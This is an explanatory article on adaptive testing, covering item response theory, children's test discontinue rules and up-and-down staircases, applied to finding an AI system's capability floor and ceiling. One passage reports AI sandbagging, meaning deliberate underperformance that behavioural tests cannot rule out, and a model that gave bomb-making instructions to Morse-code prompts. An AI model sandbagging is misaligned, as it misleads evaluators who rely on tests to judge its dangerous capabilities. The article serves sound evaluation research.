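# Adaptive testing with graded items to find the floor and ceiling of an AI system's capabilities

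## Graded items, floors and ceilings, and how an adaptive test works

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far, giving a harder one after a success and an easier one after a failure. Testers use this method to find, with few questions, the level an AI system handles reliably and the level at which it reliably fails.

Suppose a tester gives a language model an adaptive test, using mathematics questions of known difficulty, and decides beforehand to stop after five. The model solves the first question, of medium difficulty, and a harder second one, then fails a third that is harder still. The fourth is only slightly harder than the second, and the model solves it. The fifth is slightly easier than the third, and the model fails it. Five answers are thin evidence, but the model's level probably lies somewhere around the difficulty of the last two questions. In *Position*,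 Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that fails an item of difficulty 0.8 and solves one of difficulty 0.6. Its ability probably lies between the two, and a tester gains little by trying it on anything harder.

Adaptive tests are attractive mainly because they cost less to run. Zhuang and colleagues cite a 2023 figure of more than 4,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or $10,000 in access fees, for running a single language model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Money spent on questions whose outcome the tester could have predicted is almost wasted. Examiners of people faced the same problem much earlier, and research on adaptive tests goes back to the 1950s. Exams such as the GRE, used for admission to graduate school in the United States, are now adaptive.

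An item is one question or task together with its scoring rule. A graded sequence is a series of items, or blocks of items, in order of difficulty. An item bank is a stock of items from which a computer can pick in any order. Calibration means estimating each item's difficulty from the answers of many earlier test-takers. The full battery is every item in the bank, given to every system. Researchers often compare an adaptive test with the full battery by replay, which means running the adaptive procedure on recorded answers to see whether it gives the same result.

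### The four parts of the procedure

In every adaptive test, the tester decides in advance where to start, how to move between items, when to stop and how to score the results.

When nothing is known about the test-taker, it makes sense to start with an item of average difficulty. *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024) describes a physics test that starts with the item that would be most informative about an average student. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a medical test that starts with a random item instead. A bad start wastes a few items, which matters in a ten-item test but hardly at all in a hundred-item test.

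The simplest adaptive rule, called a staircase, moves one difficulty level up after a success and one down after a failure. In computerized adaptive testing (CAT), a program instead re-estimates the test-taker's ability after each answer, then picks the unused item that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the five-item example in *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade* (2025), difficulty still rises after a right answer and falls after a wrong one, as in a staircase, but the size of each change depends on all the test-taker's answers so far.

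Stopping rules vary more, because they depend on what the tester wants to know. A fixed number of items is easy to budget for. A discontinue rule ends a graded sequence after a set number of failures, as in some children's tests. A precision rule ends the test once the standard error, the expected size of the error in the ability estimate, falls below a chosen value. A tester who only wants to know which of several models is best can stop even sooner. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that ends the test when the order of every neighbouring pair of models is established with 95% confidence, or when the budget runs out, in which case any pair still unresolved counts as a tie. In replays on five text-generation benchmarks, this rule used 32% fewer items than an adaptive test of fixed length.

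Unlike an ordinary exam, an adaptive test needs a score that accounts for how hard the items were. If the test matches the difficulty of its items to the test-taker's ability, a weak model and a strong one will both get about half of them right, so the percentage of correct answers is useless for comparing them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, make the general point that total scores are suitable when all test-takers answer the same items but can fail altogether when they answer different ones.

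### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models that does this. It gives each test-taker a position called ability, gives each item a position called difficulty, and puts both on the same scale. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of success depends only on the distance between them:

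P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A system has exactly a 50% chance of succeeding on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance rises to 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. It falls to 27% at one unit below, 12% at two and 5% at three.

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong test-takers from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and gives each item a discrimination, usually written *a*:

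P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The higher an item's discrimination, *a*, the more steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. When *a* is low, a single answer is weak evidence of ability, whether right or wrong. Discrimination can also be negative, meaning that weaker systems do better on the item than stronger ones, usually because the item is broken. Zhuang and colleagues give an example from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in which a faulty answer key produced a strongly negative value. Balkır and colleagues remove items with negative discrimination from the bank before testing begins.

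The numbers on the scale are relative to the group used to calibrate it. In the basic form of the formula that Balkır and colleagues use, difficulty is the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, where *p* is the average score of the calibration models on the item. An item on which they average 80% has a difficulty of −1.39, and one on which they average 20% has a difficulty of +1.39. Zero is the level of the average model. Recalibrating with a stronger group of models shifts every number. A tester also can't simply reuse difficulties from human examinees. Comparing 9.12 with 9.9 is trivial for most adults, but Zhuang and colleagues mention it as a question that has confused language models.

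Balkır and colleagues report that using only 2% of the items at test time produced rankings with a rank correlation of 0.75 with those from the full battery. The 2% excludes the one-time work of calibrating the items, which they expect the savings to offset after roughly 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. A laboratory that wants to test three models once would therefore do better to give them the full battery.

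### Information and standard error

The standard way to choose the next item uses Fisher information, a measure of how much one answer is expected to reveal about ability. For the Rasch model it is P × (1 − P), and for the two-parameter model it is a² × P × (1 − P). *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023) explains that an item is most informative about a test-taker when we are least certain whether they will get it right. At a 50% chance of a correct answer, a Rasch item yields 0.25 units of information. At 80% it yields 0.16, and at 95% less than 0.05.

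Information adds up over items, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the sum:

standard error = 1 / √(sum of the items' information)

We can now put numbers on the five-question run from the beginning. Suppose the program starts by assuming that abilities are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, which adds one unit of information. It uses the Rasch model, takes the most probable ability after each answer as its estimate, and picks the next item to match that estimate.

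| Item | Difficulty | Result | Ability estimate afterwards | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | solved | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | solved | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.74 | failed | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.45 | solved | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.70 | failed | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The estimate settles quickly, but its standard error takes longer to shrink. A Rasch item can give at most 0.25 units of information, so reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes at least 16 items, and reaching 0.3 takes at least 45. These minimums assume that the items alone supply the information and that every item matches the system perfectly. Halving the error takes four times as many items. An adaptive test can skip items that would have revealed nothing, but it cannot raise the 0.25 limit.

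The best items also differ from one system to the next. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) asks whether one fixed selection could be optimal both for a language model early in training, when it predicts words almost at random, and for a highly capable one. Under these formulas it could not, because an item that the capable model has an even chance of getting right is one that the early model would almost certainly get wrong.

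### Where the floor and the ceiling lie

A system's capability floor is the hardest level at which it still meets a stated high success rate, here at least 80%, having also met it at every easier level. Its capability ceiling is the easiest level at which its success rate falls to a stated low rate, here 20% or less, and stays that low at every harder level. Both hold only under the conditions of the test.

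Under the Rasch model, the floor and ceiling follow directly from the ability estimate. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.39, so the floor lies 1.39 units below the estimate. At the ceiling the odds are one to four, so it lies 1.39 units above the estimate. The distance between them is 2.77 units for every system. The five-item run gave an estimate of 0.48, so its floor is about −0.9 and its ceiling about 1.9.

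All five items had difficulties between 0 and 0.74, far from both the 80% and 20% points, because items with even odds of success give the most information about ability. The program extrapolated to those two points from the assumed shape of the curve, which is normal for CAT. A tester who distrusts the curve can use some items near the predicted floor and ceiling, but items with an 80% chance of success give less information, so it takes over 50% more of them to reach the same standard error.

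When items discriminate less, the floor and the ceiling are farther apart. The distance between them is 2.77 divided by *a*, so lowering the discrimination from 1 to 0.5 doubles the distance to 5.55 units. Within this band, the system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Each item also yields a quarter as much information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes 178 items instead of 45. More testing reduces the standard error but doesn't narrow the band, because its width depends on the items.

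A blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so even the hardest items don't bring success down to 20%, and the ceiling as defined does not exist. The three-parameter model accounts for guessing by adding a minimum chance of success, *c*, to the formula. With *c* at 0.25 and *a* at 1, the 80% floor is only 1.01 units below the ability estimate. Testers who want a ceiling from multiple-choice items must first correct the success rate for guessing.

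People also use "floor" and "ceiling" for faults of the test itself. A ceiling effect occurs when all the items are too easy to tell systems apart, and a floor effect when they are all too hard. If the hardest item in a bank has difficulty 2, a system with ability 5 solves it 95% of the time and a system with ability 7 more than 99% of the time, so the test can barely distinguish them. Even a hundred items at difficulty 2 would leave a standard error of 0.47 for the system with ability 5, compared with 0.2 for a hundred well-matched items. If a system solves every item, the results set no upper limit on its ability, and only the program's starting assumption keeps the estimate finite.

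A third limit is the most a system could do under any conditions. It matters most for safety and is the hardest to find. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, computing power and further training to bring out what a system can do, and *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different elicitation procedures expose different fractions of a model's behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. A test with items only in plain English would have missed this, however carefully the items were selected. The same document concludes more generally that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

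The system may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that behavioural tests can establish a lower bound on a system's capability, but no upper bound unless the system cooperates, because a system with an ability can behave exactly like one without it. The 20% ceiling therefore applies only to the conditions of the test, and the system may be capable of more.

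### Choosing blocks, and testing against a cut-off

CAT usually picks one item at a time, while multistage testing picks a block of items. For example, every test-taker might start with the same ten items of medium difficulty. Those who get seven or more right then go on to a hard block, those who get three or fewer right go to an easy one, and the rest go to another medium one. Multistage testing adapts less finely, since a test-taker who is clearly in the wrong block still has to finish it. But the designer can check beforehand that each block covers a balance of subjects, and the tester can run all the items in a block on an AI system at the same time. When each task takes hours, running them in parallel may matter more than needing a few fewer items.

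A tester may also not need an ability estimate. Classification testing determines only whether the test-taker is above or below a cut-off, as in a licensing exam. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, are also classification tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says they aim to assess whether a system is approaching or has passed a capability threshold, a level set in advance that triggers safeguards or further tests. It also warns that such thresholds can be abstract, so the items are often stand-ins, such as a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen instead of a test of whether an amateur can actually build a weapon. A test can classify a system accurately on the stand-in without establishing whether it has reached the threshold for the dangerous capability.

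The best-known stopping rule for classification is the sequential probability ratio test. The tester picks one ability slightly above the cut-off and one slightly below. After each answer, the tester divides the probability of all the answers so far at the higher ability by their probability at the lower one. Suppose the cut-off is 1, the two abilities are 1.5 and 0.5, and every item has difficulty 1. Each success then multiplies the ratio by 1.65, and each failure divides it by 1.65. If the tester accepts an error rate of about 5% in each direction, the test ends when the ratio passes 19 or drops below 1/19, which happens once the numbers of successes and failures differ by six. A system with an ability of 3 reaches that point in about eight items. A system exactly at the cut-off needs 36 on average and may need far more, so in practice testers also set a maximum length.

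How difficult the items should be is less settled. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) describes procedures that pick the most informative item at either the cut-off or the current ability estimate. It also cites simulations from 1999 in which a different measure, Kullback-Leibler information, did better than both in some settings. The choice hardly matters for a system far from the cut-off, since almost any sensible rule will classify it quickly.

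### Two assumptions

All of this depends on two assumptions about the items. The first is that the chance of success falls steadily as difficulty rises. Otherwise, failing an item would be no reason to expect failure on harder ones, and a tester who stopped there could miss successes on harder items, as has happened with AI systems. Even IRT models don't all guarantee that success falls with difficulty. Chen and colleagues describe the usual requirement, which is that the chance of success on each item rises with ability. In the Rasch model, this also makes each system's chance of success fall as difficulty rises, but in the two-parameter model, a system can have a better chance on a harder item. For example, a system of ability 0 has a 62% chance on an item with difficulty −1 and discrimination 0.5, and a 73% chance on one with difficulty −0.5 and discrimination 2.

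The second assumption is that the items measure one ability and that answers to different items are unrelated once this ability is taken into account. This lets the program add up information from different items. Rewordings of a single question can violate the assumption, since a model that misreads one version may well misread the next. *Position* (2025), a different paper from the one of the same name by Zhuang and colleagues, nevertheless describes an adaptive algorithm that gives the model several variants of each item and counts the information from every variant in full. If the model tends to fail the variants together, the standard error will be too small.

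Zhuang and colleagues think adaptive testing is promising for AI. Most language models share an architecture, a training objective and probably much of their training data, and the paper cites work that predicted new models' results from older models' records with an R² above 95%. This is evidence of regularity across models, but a benchmark average can be predictable even when the order in which a particular model finds the items difficult is not. The paper leaves open whether the theory of human testing carries over fully to machines. If a model is excellent at algebra and poor at geometry, an adaptive test on a mixed bank will give it a single middling ability estimate with an acceptable standard error, and a floor and ceiling that are wrong for both subjects.

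## A children's vocabulary test that stops after too many errors

The British Picture Vocabulary Scale measures how many spoken words a child understands. An examiner says a word, and the child picks the matching picture out of four. The Norwegian version of the second edition has 144 items in 12 blocks of 12, each block harder than the one before. The examiner ends the test after any block in which the child makes eight or more errors. The examiner can apply this discontinue rule, also called a ceiling rule, by counting errors, without a computer or an ability estimate.

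Chen, Brinchmann and Braeken (2025), in *Setting Discontinue Rules for Progressive Tests*, examined what would happen if the examiner stopped sooner. They applied stricter rules to the records of 209 Norwegian six-year-olds, ignoring every answer after the new stopping point. Test manuals rarely explain the choice of rule, and the main American and European standards for reviewing tests don't require them to.

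### Where the test starts

A basal rule lets the examiner skip items that are probably too easy for the child, much as the discontinue rule lets the examiner skip items that are probably too hard. *Basal and Ceiling Rules* (Page, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The examiner starts at a point that depends on the child's age. If the child doesn't do well enough there, the examiner works backwards through easier items until the child does. The child then gets credit for all the items below that point without seeing them.

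The Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test has the same design. According to a University of Cambridge description, the child must complete a set of 12 items with at most one error to establish the basal set, and the test ends at a set with eight or more errors. The score is the number of the last item in that final set, minus all the errors. Suppose a child starts at set 4 and makes two errors. The examiner goes back to set 3, where the child makes one error, and then moves up to sets 5, 6 and 7, where the child makes three, five and nine. The last item in set 7 is number 84 and the errors add up to 20, so the score is 64. The examiner gave 60 items, and 24 of the 64 points are for items in sets 1 and 2, which the child never saw.

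To earn those points, a child must make at most one error in a set. A child with an 80% chance of answering each item correctly does this only 27% of the time, while a child with a 95% chance does it 88% of the time. A basal set is therefore evidence of a capability floor with a success rate well above 80%, as long as the items below it are easier.

### Why the examiner allows so many errors

If everyone who failed an item also failed every harder one, an examiner could stop the test at the first error. Psychologists call a test with this property a Guttman scale. A score of three out of six on such a test always means that the person solved the three easiest items. But children sometimes miss words they know and guess correctly on words they don't, so stopping at the first error would end the test too early for many of them.

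A child who guesses at random among the four pictures has a 75% chance of an error on each item and averages nine errors per block. The chance of making fewer than eight, and so going on to the next block, is about 16%. The chance of getting through two blocks in a row this way is about 2.5%, so guessing usually adds at most one block.

Guessing also changes what a given number of errors means. If children guess the words they don't know, a child who knows 11% of the words in a block will make eight errors on average, one who knows 22% will make seven, and one who knows 56% will make four. A four-error rule would therefore tend to stop children while they still knew about half the words in a block.

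The chance of being stopped rises quickly as the rule allows fewer errors. A child who knows a third of the words in a block and guesses the rest has an even chance of getting each item right. The eight-error rule stops this child 19% of the time, a seven-error rule 39% and a five-error rule 81%.

### What stricter rules cost

Chen and colleagues measured efficiency mainly by the median number of items, and accuracy by how far the new scores departed from the old ones. They plotted one against the other for every candidate rule. Some of the results for the six-year-olds were:

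| Errors in a block that end the test | Median items | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores | Rank correlation with eight-error scores | False positives in screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (current rule) | 108 | 73 | 11.9 | – | – |
| 7 | 84 | 69 | 11.8 | 0.88 | 5% |
| 5 | 72 | 62 | 9.6 | 0.76 | 24% |

A false positive here is a child who scores below a cut-off for extra help, set at about the 20th percentile, under the stricter rule but would have scored above it under the eight-error rule. The opposite mistake can't happen, because stopping sooner never raises a raw score.

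Stopping the test after seven errors instead of eight saves 24 items at the median and leaves 60% of the scores unchanged. But the mean falls by four points, so the other 40% must lose about ten points on average. The worst-affected child would lose 30 points and drop 58 percentile ranks. A child who does badly on one block gets no credit for the correct answers they would have given in later blocks.

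A four-error rule is even harder to justify. Its median length is 72 items, the same as with five errors, because the test can only stop at the end of a block, but the median loss rises from ten points to 15, and the largest loss is 39. A two-error rule would halve the length of the test but produce 75% false positives.

All these comparisons treat the scores from the eight-error rule as correct, which they may not be. The examiners stopped testing when a child met that rule, so nobody knows how the children would have done on the remaining items. Only five of the 209 children reached item 144. The data can show that stopping after seven errors is worse than stopping after eight, but not whether eight is too few.

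Yudiana, Hendriks and colleagues (2025), in *The Adaptation of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children*, gave 221 Indonesian children every item in a translated intelligence test. They then reordered the items by how hard the children had found them, applied the test's discontinue rules, and compared the results with the full test. The average subtest score fell only slightly, from 20.29 to 19.38, but an average can hide large individual losses, as the Norwegian figures show. Internal consistency, a measure of how well the items in a subtest agree with one another, rose from 0.84 to 0.88. The researchers suggest that children had been guessing on hard multiple-choice items and that the rules removed these guesses. Some of the rise may be artificial, however, because the rules mark every item after the stopping point wrong, which makes those items agree perfectly.

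### Choosing a rule

Chen and colleagues conclude that there is probably no single best discontinue rule for a test. For a diagnosis, they would accept only a rule that changes nobody's score, which on the Norwegian data means keeping the eight-error rule. For research on groups, they think seven errors is defensible but five is not. For screening, they advise deciding beforehand how many false positives are acceptable. If the limit is 10%, the examiner could stop six-year-olds after seven errors and four-year-olds after six.

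Publishers have sometimes used a fixed standard instead. The manual for the fifth American edition of the Wechsler children's test required a rank correlation of at least 0.98 between scores before and after the rule was applied, changes to fewer than 5% of scores, and an average difference of no more than two points. The seven-error rule would fail all three requirements. Chen and colleagues point out that the manual doesn't explain the choice of 0.98.

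The stopping rule should also fit the test. Counting errors within a block makes sense for vocabulary, where the 12 words in a block are about equally hard and no single word matters much. The Test for Reception of Grammar has blocks of four items, each covering one grammatical rule. A child who gets any of the four wrong fails the block, since an error suggests that the child hasn't fully mastered the rule. The test ends after five failed blocks in a row. Tests whose items get harder one by one, such as a memory test with longer and longer sequences, usually stop after a few consecutive errors.

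### Three failures in a row

Many intelligence tests stop after three consecutive errors, but bad luck can easily trigger this rule. A test-taker with a 50% chance of answering each item correctly will fail three given items in a row one time in eight. Over ten items, they have a 51% chance of failing three in a row at some point.

Stopping after a run of errors does little harm if the run comes near the test-taker's true level, but sometimes it comes well below that level. Wolfe and Linacre (2000), in *How Much Bias in answer till 3 wrong?*, simulated a test that followed the Rasch model. The first item was three units below the test-taker's ability, where the chance of success is 95%. The items then got harder in equal steps, and the test stopped after three straight failures. The average bias was negligible, but the effect on individual test-takers could be very large. Wolfe and Linacre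 warned against using the rule when items are closely spaced in difficulty.

The warning is needed because, under this rule, finer grading makes it more likely that a test-taker will be stopped early by chance. With items one unit apart, a test-taker meets only three items easier than their own level, and fails all three about once in 660 tests. With items a tenth of a unit apart, there are 30 such items, and 32% of test-takers would fail three in a row and be stopped before seeing an item as hard as their ability.

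Basaraba, Yovanoff and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stopping Rules for Fixed-Form Formative Assessments*, looked at the answers of a small sample of 48 pupils to an algebra test with three subtests. After two consecutive errors, the pupils got the next item right 27% of the time in one subtest, 19% in another and 46% in the third. When the researchers used an IRT model to account for item difficulty, the figures were 28% or 29% in all three. They suggest giving at least eight items before letting two errors end a subtest.

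### Scoring items that nobody saw

Most of these tests count the items after the stopping point as wrong. The tester stops because further correct answers seem unlikely, but the child might still have answered some of those items correctly, so the score treats predicted errors as observed ones.

Suppose a Rasch test has twelve items half a unit apart, with difficulties from −3 to 2.5. A test-taker solves the first four and fails the next three, and the test stops. The most likely ability given those seven answers is −1.14. If the tester also counts the five unseen items as failures, the estimate drops to −1.38. The standard error also drops, from 0.85 to 0.77, even though the tester has no new answers.

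*Treatment of Not-Administered Items on Individually Administered Intelligence Tests* (He and Wolfe, 2012) compared ways of handling unseen items in simulations that varied the test length, the stopping rule and the method of estimating ability. Counting the unseen items as wrong gave the worst estimates. Leaving them out, or giving the test-taker a fraction of a point for each, was more accurate. The choice mattered less with Bayesian methods, which start with an assumption about how abilities are distributed, as the program in the earlier five-item example does.

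Researchers disagree about whether it is legitimate to leave the unasked items out of the ability estimate. According to He and Wolfe, the missing answers are "nonignorable", meaning that their absence carries information about ability that the analysis has to take into account. But the stopping point under a discontinue rule depends only on answers already recorded, so a strong and a weak test-taker with the same answers would be stopped at the same point. Once those answers are in the IRT formula, the fact that the test stopped adds no information about ability, and the tester can safely calculate the estimate from the seen items alone.

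Wolfe notes that treating the items as missing makes the bias less extreme but doesn't remove it. The bias remains because an unlucky streak ends the test, whereas after a lucky streak the test continues and later items can correct the estimate. In a short test, there are few other answers to outweigh the unlucky streak.

For children, norms solve part of the problem. If the publisher scores the comparison group under the same stopping rule, everyone loses points in the same way, and an average child still scores as average. Yudiana and colleagues suggest this for the Indonesian test, but it doesn't help a child whom the rule stopped too soon. *Bidirectional associations between mental health problems and language ability* explains that the British Ability Scales, another set of children's tests, instead use the Rasch model to convert each child's raw score according to which items that child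 answered.

### The order of the items

A discontinue rule depends on the items being in order of difficulty. In the Indonesian study, the word "frugal" was translated as "hemat", an everyday word, and moved from 26th place to 13th. A question about what a shirt and shoes have in common moved from fourth to tenth. If the tester keeps the original order, children can run into hard items early and be stopped before reaching easier ones.

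An older study suggests that the format also matters. Browning, Salvia and Ysseldyke (1979), in *Technical characteristics of the peabody individual achievement test*, found seven items out of place in a multiple-choice mathematics subtest and only one in a reading subtest. Basal and ceiling rules strongly affected the average score and reliability in mathematics, but had little effect in reading. Because the mathematics subtest had more misplaced items and also allowed guessing, the study can't separate the effects of the two.

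### Giving such a test to an AI model

Part of the case for stopping early does not apply to AI models. Children get tired and discouraged by items far beyond them, and a tired child may start guessing, so a shorter test can be more accurate. A language model that answers each item in a fresh session is not affected by its earlier failures. The only remaining reason to stop is the cost of running more items, and when that is low the tester can use a lenient rule or none at all. The tester can also give the full battery to a few models first and replay several stopping rules on the results, which would provide the baseline that the Norwegian data lack.

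Repeated runs reduce the effect of bad luck. A model with a 50% chance of passing each of three items will fail all three in both of two independent runs only once in 64 times. But a model may fail the same item every time because it lacks one particular fact. Repeating the item then confirms the failure but doesn't show that the model can't pass other items of the same difficulty. New items at that level would be better evidence.

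A model choosing at random among four options gets past the eight-error rule 16% of the time, the same as a child who guesses. Testers can reduce that rate by asking the model for a written answer instead of a choice, though examiners often can't ask small children for one.

The starting points in a children's test are based on what typical children of each age can do, but language models have no comparable age norms. Examiners have sometimes had to choose starting points without relying on a person's actual age, too. Ashworth, Palikara and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Face-to-Face Performance on Two Cognitive Tasks*, tested ten- and eleven-year-olds with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability. For the children tested online, they chose the starting set for a mental age of five to six. In *Comparison of Receptive Verbal Abilities Assessed Using the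 KBIT-2 and BPVS3*, a study of adults with Down syndrome, the researchers chose starting points from what they already knew of each person's verbal ability, including an earlier test. A tester could likewise start a new model near the level its predecessor reached. If that is too hard, the tester follows the basal rule and goes back to easier blocks.

Crediting a model with easy items it hasn't seen is harder to justify. The practice relies on long experience of the order in which children learn words. The order of difficulty may differ for a language model, so the tester should order the blocks by other models' results and try at least a few items from each block below the basal set before counting the whole block as solved.

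## The up-and-down staircase, from explosives to language models

A children's vocabulary test ends once the items become too hard for the child. In an up-and-down staircase, the tester continues past that point, giving an easier item after each failure and a harder one after each success, so most of the items fall near the level where success changes to failure.

Engineers developed the up-and-down method in the 1940s to test explosives, and the statisticians Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood published an analysis of it in 1948. An engineer drops a weight onto a sample of explosive, then lowers the drop height by one step if the sample explodes and raises it by one step if it doesn't. Each drop uses a new sample, because an explosion destroys the sample and a drop that doesn't set it off may pack the powder more tightly. The drops soon hover around the height at which half the samples explode.

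For safe handling, an engineer would rather know the height at which one sample in a hundred explodes. The staircase puts few drops near that height, so the engineer must extrapolate from an assumed curve. A tester who wants an 80% floor has the same problem with a staircase that settles at 50%.

### Rules for an 80% floor and a 20% ceiling

Hearing researchers solved this by changing the rule for moving up or down. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes a family of such rules. In one, the tester makes a tone quieter only after *k* correct answers in a row, but louder after a single mistake.

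Suppose the listener has a chance *p* of answering correctly at the current level. The tone gets quieter if the next *k* answers are all correct, which has a probability of p^k, and otherwise it gets louder. When p^k is above one half, the test tends to get harder, which lowers *p*. When p^k is below one half, the test tends to get easier, which raises *p*. The staircase settles around the level where the two moves are equally likely:

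p^k = 0.5, so p = 0.5^(1/k)

The tester can also reverse the rule, making the test easier only after *k* failures in a row and harder after any success. That staircase settles where the probability of success, p, satisfies (1 − p)^k = 0.5.

| *k* | Harder after *k* successes in a row, easier after one failure | Easier after *k* failures in a row, harder after one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
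| 2 | 70.7% | 29.3% |
| 3 | 79.4% | 20.6% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 15.9% |

With *k* at 3, the two rules settle almost exactly at the 80% floor and the 20% ceiling. Stricter floors take many more trials, since settling at 95% requires 14 successes in a row before each step up.

The ceiling rule also fails on multiple-choice items. A system that guesses among four options gets three items in a row wrong only 42% of the time, so the staircase keeps climbing to the hardest level in the bank, no matter how weak the system is.

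Levitt recommends running a pair of staircases together and choosing at random which one supplies the next trial, so that the listener can't work out the rule. He tried this on five listeners, who judged whether recorded speech seemed to come from the left or the right. A pair aimed at the 70.7% and 29.3% points on the listener's response curve needed 60 trials on average, and a pair aimed at 84.1% and 15.9% needed 76. Both gave nearly the same average for the spread of the curves, 13.9 and 13.5 microseconds of delay between the ears. For one listener, the two estimates were 8.2 and 14.2 microseconds, so the estimate from a single pair can be far off.

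A pair of staircases puts items near both the floor and the ceiling, whereas a computerized adaptive test usually extrapolates to them. This matters when the curve is lopsided. In a study of people listening for a faint tone, the curve was almost a third less steep around 29.3% detection than around 70.7%. Measuring only the upper half and assuming that the lower half mirrored it would have placed the ceiling at too easy a level.

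### One run over eight levels

Suppose a bank has eight levels, from 1 (easiest) to 8, with plenty of items at each. A model follows the Rasch curve with an ability of 4.5, on a scale where each level is one unit harder than the last. Its chance of success is 82% at level 3, 62% at level 4, 38% at level 5 and 18% at level 6, so its floor is level 3 and its ceiling level 6. The tester, who knows none of this, starts at level 2, uses the simple rule (*k* = 1) and stops after six reversals. A reversal is an item at which the staircase changes direction. The results might look like this:

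| Item | Level | Result | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | solved | |
| 2 | 3 | solved | |
| 3 | 4 | solved | |
| 4 | 5 | failed | peak at 5 |
| 5 | 4 | solved | valley at 4 |
| 6 | 5 | solved | |
| 7 | 6 | failed | peak at 6 |
| 8 | 5 | failed | |
| 9 | 4 | solved | valley at 4 |
| 10 | 5 | failed | peak at 5 |
| 11 | 4 | solved | valley at 4 |

The six reversals average 4.67, close to the true 4.5. Averaging is simpler than fitting a curve, and Levitt cites simulations in which it did better than the standard statistical method in experiments of fewer than 30 trials, and almost as well in large ones. Averaging works best when the curve is roughly symmetrical.

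The obvious alternative, ten items at every level, takes 80 items instead of 11. Fixed designs waste trials on sounds that are clearly audible or clearly inaudible, according to a hearing-laboratory guide on MIT OpenCourseWare. Here, the 20 items at levels 1 and 8 would supply only about 6% of the information about the model's ability.

But comparing 11 items with 80 exaggerates the saving, because the shorter run is also less precise. If the tester fits a Rasch curve to the answers, the 11 items give a standard error of 0.67 levels and the 80 items give 0.32. A simple staircase would need about 48 items to be as precise as the 80, a saving of 40%.

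The saving shrinks further if the tester tests near both the floor and the ceiling. Under the three-in-a-row rules, this model would produce a reversal about every four items, so two staircases of eight reversals each would take about 60 items. That is not many fewer than 80, and using all 80 also gives the success rate at every level, though not very accurately. With ten items at level 3, the model would score below 80% about a quarter of the time, and the tester would then put its floor too low.

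A staircase saves many more items when the scale is long. With 40 levels instead of eight, giving ten items at every level would take 400 items, nearly all of them far too easy or far too hard. The staircase would need only a few more items than it did with eight levels to reach the right region.

### Step size, starting point and stopping

How many more depends on the size of the steps. Levitt advises starting with large steps and shrinking them. In the schemes he discusses, a first step twice the ideal size reduces efficiency by 25%, while a first step half the ideal size eliminates almost all of it, because the steps shrink before the test has reached the right level. If the tester knows roughly where the level lies, it is enough to halve the step once, after about the third change of direction.

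The best starting point is the tester's best guess at the answer. A bad guess wastes more trials under a three-in-a-row rule, which needs three successes for every step up. *Subjective Difficulty in a Verbal Recognition-based Memory Task* (Steffener, Habeck and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using a faster rule for the opening climb. Young adults saw one to nine letters, then had to say whether a test letter had been among them. The test started at one letter and added another after each correct answer, then switched to the three-in-a-row rule after the first mistake.

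The average of all the reversals was 7.19 letters, with individual results from 4.62 to 8.44. When the participants later did the task at about their own level, they were right 83% of the time, close to the 79.4% the rule aims for. This is good evidence that the staircase works on average, but accuracy varied between people, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Because the task was a yes-or-no choice, someone who guesses is right half the time, so 79.4% correct means recognising the letter on about 59% of trials and guessing on the rest.

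Levitt recommends stopping after at least six or eight reversals, and using an even number so that peaks and valleys balance. *Perceptually-Guided Adjusted Teleporting* (2026), a virtual-reality study, used two staircases and stopped each after five reversals. One staircase started from an obvious shift in the user's position and the other from an undetectable shift, so the extra peak in one should roughly offset the extra valley in the other.

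Steffener and colleagues stopped the test after 20 reversals or seven minutes. Each trial lasted about 8.5 seconds, so seven minutes allowed about 49 trials, and the time limit probably ended the test for almost everyone. Tests of explosives often use a fixed number of trials instead. Grant (1967), in *A Combination Statistical Design For Sensitivity Testing*, reported that 50 trials was the usual recommendation and tried 20 on coal-mine explosives to save money.

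Stopping after a set number of reversals is easy, but it doesn't guarantee any particular precision, because six reversals can come by luck in only seven items. A tester who needs a given standard error should stop when the estimate reaches it, or at least set a minimum number of items.

*NEST* (Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun, 2024) describes later methods that choose the most informative stimulus after each answer. Levitt expected little gain from this in simple experiments, because a well-designed staircase already comes within about 30% of the best possible precision. He also thought staircases were safer when the tester knows little about the curve. They require only that the chance of success falls as the test gets harder, at least over the levels in use. If other assumptions behind the design are wrong, the test is less efficient but its result is still valid.

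### An intelligence test for any system

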